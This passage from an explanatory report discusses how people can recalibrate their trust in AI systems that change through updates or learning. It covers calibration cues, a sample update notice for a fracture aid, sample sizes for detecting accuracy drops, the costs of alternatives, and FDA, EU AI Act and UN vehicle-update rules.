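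### Warning people at the right moment

People may read an update notice weeks before they encounter a case it applies to. Designers can keep limits and confidence scores on the screen, but monitoring them adds to people's workload. People may also stop paying attention to them, as some health care workers did with anaesthesia alarms.

The alternative is a *calibration cue*, a signal that appears only when a person's trust seems too high or too low. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose detecting poor calibration from a person's behaviour. They define overtrust as wrongly expecting the machine to do a task better, and undertrust as wrongly expecting it to do worse. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, they found that showing cues only when needed improved both trust and team performance. The same paper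 describes a later method by Fukuchi and Yamada, which predicts whether a person will rely on the machine with and without a cue. This method reduced the number of cues while avoiding overreliance and underreliance.

To choose the right cue, the software needs an accurate estimate of the system's current accuracy. In the insurance example, the clerk did better to override the software on foreign claims before the retraining, but to accept its answers afterwards. Cues based on the old accuracy would still warn the clerk against accepting them. An update can therefore make a helpful cue harmful unless the makers also update the cue.

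Some recent methods estimate a system's reliability while people use it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports a small test of one such method at HRL Laboratories. In each of two rounds, eight people worked with two image classifiers, each right 80 per cent of the time. For each of 50 images, the screen showed whether the classifier needed help, and people had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. One classifier requested help based on the probabilities it gave each image category, and the other used a separately trained estimate of whether it was right. With the trained estimate, people's trust was about 40 per cent higher and the team performed about 5 per cent better.

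The classifiers were equally accurate, but better requests for help made one of them easier to use safely, so some of the extra trust was justified. The experiment doesn't show whether 40 per cent was the right amount. It also had very few participants, all from the company that developed the method.

The method used in the first round could also make overtrust worse. The classifier asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50 per cent and fell by five points each time a person ignored a request. This avoids bothering someone who has good reason to ignore the requests. But a person who overtrusts the classifier will also ignore them, and will then receive fewer. After four ignored requests in a row, the classifier would ask for help only when its confidence was below 30 per cent.

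Henrique and Santos' method learns from past results whether to follow the person's or the AI system's opinion in different circumstances, then marks each new opinion as one to trust or not. They applied it to data from three earlier studies and calculated that its choices would have earned 10 to 38 per cent more than people's actual decisions did. Nobody in those studies saw the markings while deciding, and people who did might ignore them or trust them too much.

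In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe another demonstration, a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions. The software estimates the user's trust mainly from whether they accept the chatbot's answers. It estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness from a general benchmark and an observer's notes. If the two estimates differ too much, it displays a warning and prompts the chatbot to respond, for example by explaining or correcting an answer.

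Ding and colleagues recorded 144 steps in 15 sessions. Corrections reduced measured overtrust in all six cases, although the software's own rules called for explanations when it detected overtrust. These cases are weak evidence that users' trust became more accurate, because measured overtrust can also fall when the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness rises. The researchers also intended the software to respond sooner when the stakes were higher, but its risk-based thresholds did not have this effect.

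### When explanations help people check

Adding an explanation to any of these messages may not improve it, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Wang and Yin cite research in which explanations led people with little knowledge of a subject to rely too much on an AI system. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI system to do better together than either would alone.

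*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five studies in which a total of 731 people worked with a simulated AI system to find the exit of a maze. How much they over-relied on the system depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much they could earn. The paper argues that some explanations in earlier research may have failed to reduce overreliance because they did not make the system's answers much easier to check.

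This suggests choosing explanations that help people check the answer. An outline around a suspected fracture shows a doctor where to look. A statement that bone texture contributed 40 per cent to the result may sound convincing, but the doctor would still have to examine the whole image. Similarly, an update notice with examples of new errors gives users something to check, while a claim of "improved reasoning" does not.

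### A sample update notice

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for fractures in wrist X-rays. The makers are replacing it with a new version and ending support for the old one. They have tested both versions on 1,000 earlier X-rays from the hospital, 800 of adults and 200 of children. Accuracy rose from 90 to 96 per cent for adults but fell from 95 to 85 per cent for children. Overall, it rose from 91.0 to 93.8 per cent. The notice might read as follows:

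| Text of the notice | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The wrist X-ray aid changed on 12 March. Your experience with the old version may no longer apply. | Participants in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment could not reliably tell when a model had changed. |
| It is now right more often for adults (96%, up from 90%) but less often for children (85%, down from 95%). | People may assume that an update is an improvement, as Wang and Yin suspect, and the overall figure would support that assumption. |
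| It now reads 60 X-rays correctly that the old version got wrong, but gets 32 wrong that the old version read correctly. Open the clearest examples of each. | Seeing the largest difference helped Solomon and colleagues' participants reject harmful updates. Showing both gains and losses avoids a one-sided example. |
| It can confuse a child's growth plate with a fracture. Read every child's X-ray yourself. | Doctors can recognise these cases in advance. In the Ulm simulator, trust fell less after a malfunction that people had learned to expect. |
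| When it shows 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time for adults but 75% of the time for children. | Continually updated confidence helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, but a score can mislead if its meaning differs between groups. |
| It misses more fractures in children than before. A missed fracture can affect how the bone grows. | Better overall accuracy can hide an increase in costly errors. |
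| It does not learn from your corrections. We will announce the next change. | People who know little about AI may expect a system to correct itself. |
| You will see a reminder only if you accept a child's result without opening the X-ray. | Okamura and Yamada propose intervening when a person's behaviour suggests poor calibration, rather than continuously. |

Most of the findings behind this notice come from games and simulators, so the hospital should test it before relying on it. It could give the full notice to half of its doctors and a bare announcement to the rest, then compare how many of the aid's errors each group catches. Asking the doctors which notice they prefer would be a poor test, because the Technion participants rated the familiar replay well even though it left them worse at rejecting harmful updates.

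Eight lines may be too many for a busy emergency department. If there is room for only one, it should be the instruction to read every child's X-ray, because the old version was correct on 95 per cent of them and doctors may have stopped checking.

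## Whether recalibration has to be continual

The hospital's notice asks doctors to revise their trust once, on the day of an update. A stronger claim is that people who work with learning automation have to keep revising their trust for as long as they use it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should rely on a system according to how trustworthy it is now.
2. Learning changes how trustworthy the system is.
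3. People do not notice the change without help.
4. People therefore have to revise their trust for as long as the system learns.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. If people can't notice a change, telling them to keep revising their trust gives them nothing to base the revisions on. Someone who moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result will keep revising it forever, but while the system stays the same, they are only responding to chance. People need evidence that separates a real change from bad luck, and they need it most when the change would affect what they should do.

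### When reliance can stay the same

Some changes in a system don't affect how much a person should rely on it. In a 2021 paper that the National Academies quote, Chiou and Lee show why calibration doesn't matter when a person and a machine perform very similarly. They use *situation structures*, tables that list two parties' choices and the result of each combination.

Suppose a clerk and a program each sort 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and get the same 100 wrong. Whether the clerk accepts all the program's answers, overrides them all or tosses a coin each time, 900 claims will be sorted correctly. Knowing the program's accuracy can't help the clerk choose between their answers, because the two are always both right or both wrong.

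But retraining can end this overlap. If an update corrects 60 of the shared errors, a clerk who overrides every answer will still get those 60 claims wrong. Even while the overlap lasts, the employer needs to know that 100 claims in 1,000 get the wrong answer before deciding whether to pay a specialist to review them. So Chiou and Lee's point applies to choosing between the person's answer and the machine's, but not to asking someone else.

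Their point about freeing a person's attention has a similar effect. Suppose a dispatcher makes 3 errors in every 100 routine requests and the software makes 6. If each error costs £20, leaving 100 requests to the software costs an extra £60. If this gives the dispatcher time for emergency work worth £200, relying on the software is the better choice until it makes 13 errors in 100.

The software's accuracy could therefore move anywhere between 88 and 100 per cent without changing what the dispatcher should do. If the dispatcher's trust stayed the same, it would match the software's accuracy less well, but this would do no harm. At 88 per cent, however, a further fall of two points would make relying on the software a mistake. People need to follow a system's trustworthiness more closely when it is near a point where another decision becomes better.

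The argument also assumes that the person has to adapt to the system. The National Academies committee wants researchers to look beyond calibration to *directability*, the ability of people and machines to influence each other's behaviour. An operator who can tell a program to leave wider margins between aircraft has less need to learn exactly how narrow its margins have become. But the operator still has to know whether the program follows the instruction, which an update could also change.

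### Change without learning, and learning without change

A system that its makers retrain once a year doesn't learn between releases. If users adjust their trust properly after a release and their cases stay the same, that trust can stay accurate until the next one. A system that learns in use, however, may change on any day, but the changes may become smaller as it gains experience, or affect cases that a particular user never sees.

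Concept drift can also change how trustworthy a system is, even when the system learns nothing. People may therefore have to keep revising their trust for as long as either the system or its surroundings can change, not only while the system is learning.

*HSI Processes and Measures of Human-AI Team Collaboration and Performance* (2022), a chapter by a National Academies committee on designing and testing teams of people and AI, recommends testing software with people before each update, especially if the update affects how they interact with it. It also recommends routine tests after deployment whenever the environment changes or the software changes in a "meaningful" way. The committee acknowledges that somebody still has to define "meaningful". It warns that seemingly small changes can have unexpected results, so the size of a code change is a poor guide to whether it is meaningful.

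### How many checks it takes to notice a change

People can miss or ignore even large failures. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. A gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to notice. Most participants in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment could not tell when the model had changed. Lebiere and colleagues consider adaptive support necessary for people to rely on automation appropriately.

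Statistics set a limit that even an attentive person can't avoid. Suppose a system has been right 95 per cent of the time, and a user wants to find out whether its accuracy has fallen to 90 per cent. The user checks a random sample of answers and counts the errors. A reasonable test might have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The usual approximation for the number of checks is:

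checks = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 149

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the 20 per cent chance of missing a real fall. The square roots measure how much single results vary at each level of accuracy. The formula divides by the size of the fall and squares the result, so halving the fall roughly quadruples the required sample.

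The user therefore needs about 150 checks. On average, they will find 7.5 errors if accuracy is still 95 per cent and 15 if it has fallen to 90. Because errors come in whole numbers, the user can't hit both targets exactly. An alarm set at 12 or more errors would catch the fall 83 per cent of the time, with a 7 per cent chance of a false alarm. Setting it at 13 would lower those chances to 75 and 4 per cent.

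The next table shows how long this takes if each user checks two answers every working day:

| Fall in accuracy | Checks needed | Working days for one user | Working days for 50 users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 43 | 22 | 1 |
| 95% to 90% | about 150 | 75 | 2 |
| 95% to 93% | about 820 | 410 | 9 |

If the makers release an update every month, one user has time for about 42 checks between releases. If the user treats five errors as an alarm, they will detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent only 41 per cent of the time. They could sensibly react to a very large fall, but they can't tell from their own checks whether each release is five points worse, so they don't have the evidence to recalibrate continually.

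An organisation with 50 such users can find out in two days if somebody records the results in one place and the users have the same version and similar cases. If only one claim in five has foreign documents, the organisation would need about 750 random checks to include 150 such claims, so it would do better to sample them deliberately. Pooling results is less useful for a system that adapts to each user.

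If an organisation runs this test every month, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. To reduce that risk, it could test another 150 cases after each alarm and act only if both tests indicate a fall. In a month when nothing has changed, the chance that both tests give a false alarm would be 1 in 400, but the organisation would confirm only 64 per cent of real falls at the first attempt.

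When an organisation pools its checks, it monitors the system continually, and users revise their trust only when the results give them a reason. This is easier for users than watching for changes themselves. But the organisation has to pass the results on, and a doctor with unusual patients can't assume that a steady average applies to those patients.

### What the alternatives cost

People could also avoid updates, check every answer, or test the system only after something has happened. Suppose an office uses a system that is 95 per cent accurate. A check costs £2 and catches any error, while an uncaught error costs £30. Errors then cost £1.50 per unchecked case on average, so the office saves money by not checking. If accuracy fell to 90 per cent, that average would rise to £3, and the office would save money by checking every case.

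An update could now lower accuracy to 90 per cent, leave it unchanged or raise it to 98 per cent. The table gives the expected cost of each approach in the first month, and the last column gives that cost if the three outcomes are equally likely. The tests use the targets from the calculation above.

| Approach | Falls to 90% | Stays at 95% | Rises to 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the update and check nothing | £3,000 | £1,500 | £600 | £1,700 |
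| Install the update and check everything | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Keep the old version and check nothing | £1,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Check the first 150 cases, then check the rest if accuracy seems to have fallen | £2,170 | £1,596 | £810 | £1,525 |
| Check the first 150 cases, then go back to the old version if accuracy seems to have fallen | £1,830 | £1,575 | £810 | £1,405 |

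Checking the first 150 cases costs £300. If accuracy is still 95 per cent, the checks catch errors that would have cost £225, so the net cost is £75. If accuracy has fallen to 90 per cent, they catch errors that would have cost £450, so the net saving is £150.

The ranking depends on the numbers. If an uncaught error cost £200, then at all three levels of accuracy, checking every case would be cheaper than checking none. The office would check everything regardless of the update, so it would have little reason to keep adjusting its trust.

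#### Keeping the old version

A maker *freezes* a system when it stops changing it. A customer *pins* a version when they keep using it after the maker releases a newer one. Either lets people keep a mental model that took them months to build. In the example, however, refusing an update that would have raised accuracy to 98 per cent would cost the office £900 a month, and the office might also miss security fixes.

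The table assumes that the old version stays 95 per cent accurate, but its accuracy may drift if the cases change. The National Academies committee found that the US Department of Defense had no system for checking periodically whether its AI had drifted in this way, or for telling operators how well the AI suited the problem at hand. The committee proposed a maintenance workforce, as there is for aircraft, to look after the data, keep reassessing accuracy and set the thresholds for retraining. A frozen version therefore still needs periodic testing, even though it has no updates to test.

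Other parts of a product may still change after a customer pins the model. The bugs that worsened some of Claude's answers in 2025 were in Anthropic's infrastructure, so staying with the same model would not have protected users from them. A maker can also retire the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Customers who have skipped several releases will then have to learn all the changes at once.

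#### Checking the output

A person who checks every answer thoroughly doesn't need an accurate estimate of the system's reliability to catch its errors. Checking costs a predictable £2,000 a month in the example, but the office pays this even when the system is right 98 per cent of the time. The example also assumes, optimistically, that a check catches every error. If the checker starts to trust the system and looks less carefully, the office will pay for the checks and still miss some of the errors.

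#### Recalibrating after an update or an alarm

Testing the system only when something has happened, such as a new release, takes less work than constant checking, but someone has to know about it. Users have no reason to run a test after an unannounced change, so this approach needs either a maker who announces changes or an organisation that keeps running a small sample of checks.

Alarms can work the same way for people's trust during use. With calibration cues like Okamura and Yamada's, the person recalibrates only occasionally, but the software has to keep checking for signs that the person's trust is poorly calibrated.

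*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes how much measurement continuous calibration requires. In this project, software flies an aircraft in a simulated dogfight, and a pilot with other work to do can take over at any time. Sensors record signs of the pilot's trust, such as heart rate and eye movements, along with how often the pilot takes control. A separate program estimates how trustworthy the software is from its past performance in similar situations. The display has to change whenever the pilot's trust and that estimate don't match.

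The display gave the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, but this was hard to calculate, and an unreliable figure would not have been useful. The flying software revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed that people could follow. Pilots found an indicator of whether the aircraft was attacking or defending useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was defending. These are early findings from virtual reality, and Taylor gives no figures for the effect on performance, but they suggest that more frequent information can be harder to use.

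### Rules that limit change

Regulators can reduce the need for recalibration by limiting how far a system may change, or make recalibration easier by requiring makers to tell users about changes. Most rules for systems that change do more to limit the changes than to inform users.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. A significant change normally requires another application, which would be slow for software that its makers retrain often. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a company can instead seek approval in advance for a set of planned changes.

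In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The company first describes each change, including how often it expects to update the device and whether the software will make the change automatically. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version, including the standards the version must meet. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release versions that follow it without another application.

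The plan can cover a device that changes once a year or less, which the FDA calls primarily "locked", or one that changes continuously as it adapts to new data. The FDA suggests setting limits on how far automatic changes can go. A company can make the same change everywhere or adapt the device to each hospital, but if it adapts the device, hospitals can't safely pool their checks.

Standards for new versions are mainly a safety measure, but they can also spare users some recalibration. In the office example, leaving cases unchecked saves money as long as accuracy is above 93.3 per cent. If an authorised plan guaranteed at least 94 per cent on cases like the office's, staff could carry on as before through every update. If it guaranteed only 92 per cent, they would have to test each release. Such a guarantee also depends on the test data. The FDA recommends data from several sites that represent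 the patients the device is meant for, but a children's hospital could still have patients unlike most of those in the test.

The guidance's advice on labelling bears more directly on users' trust. It says labels should tell users that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how people use it. After a change, the FDA recommends updating the label to describe what changed and summarise current performance. The company should also explain how it will inform users, for example through a version history. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), the current version still recommends telling users about the plan and the updates.

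FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable, as another law firm, Knobbe Martens, points out. But the plans are based on a law Congress passed in December 2022. The law allows the FDA to require the labelling people need to use a changing device safely, and notification if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. A company that departs from its authorised plan may also be breaking the law by selling the device. None of this requires the company to measure whether doctors' trust has adjusted to the change.

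#### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to *high-risk* systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Before selling one, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, however, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

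Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if hiring software learned only from the careers of people it had recommended, its data might never show that it was rejecting good candidates. Articles 15 and 43 both protect the system's performance, but neither includes guidance for users on how much to trust it.

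Article 13 is more useful for calibration because it requires instructions that include the system's accuracy and any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance. These instructions are for the organisation using the system, which may not pass them on to its staff. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to addressing overtrust. It requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. But people can be aware of that tendency without knowing how much the latest version has changed.

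The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

#### Software updates in cars

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for software updates in vehicles. According to itemis, a company that sells tools for meeting such rules, the regulation has been mandatory for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must record which functions each update may affect and confirm that the update has passed its tests. These records help make the vehicle safe, but drivers don't see them.

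The regulation also covers what drivers can learn about over-the-air updates. Before installation, they can learn the update's purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take and which functions won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, they can find out whether the installation succeeded, what it changed and whether the user manual is different. One notice may cover a group of similar updates.

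These notices give drivers a reason to recalibrate, but a driver who reads that lane changing is different may still not know whether it is better, or on which roads. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says in a summary of the rules that the user "is able to be informed", which doesn't mean the driver will read or understand the notice. UN officials have since worked on amendments. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, describes a proposed, non-mandatory guide to the amended rules that covers notices to users.

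Zastrow also lists a requirement that the vehicle be able to restore the previous version if an update fails. That helps when the installation goes wrong, but not when an update installs correctly and then handles a familiar junction worse than before. Drivers still have to test each release on familiar roads, as one Tesla user in Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews did.
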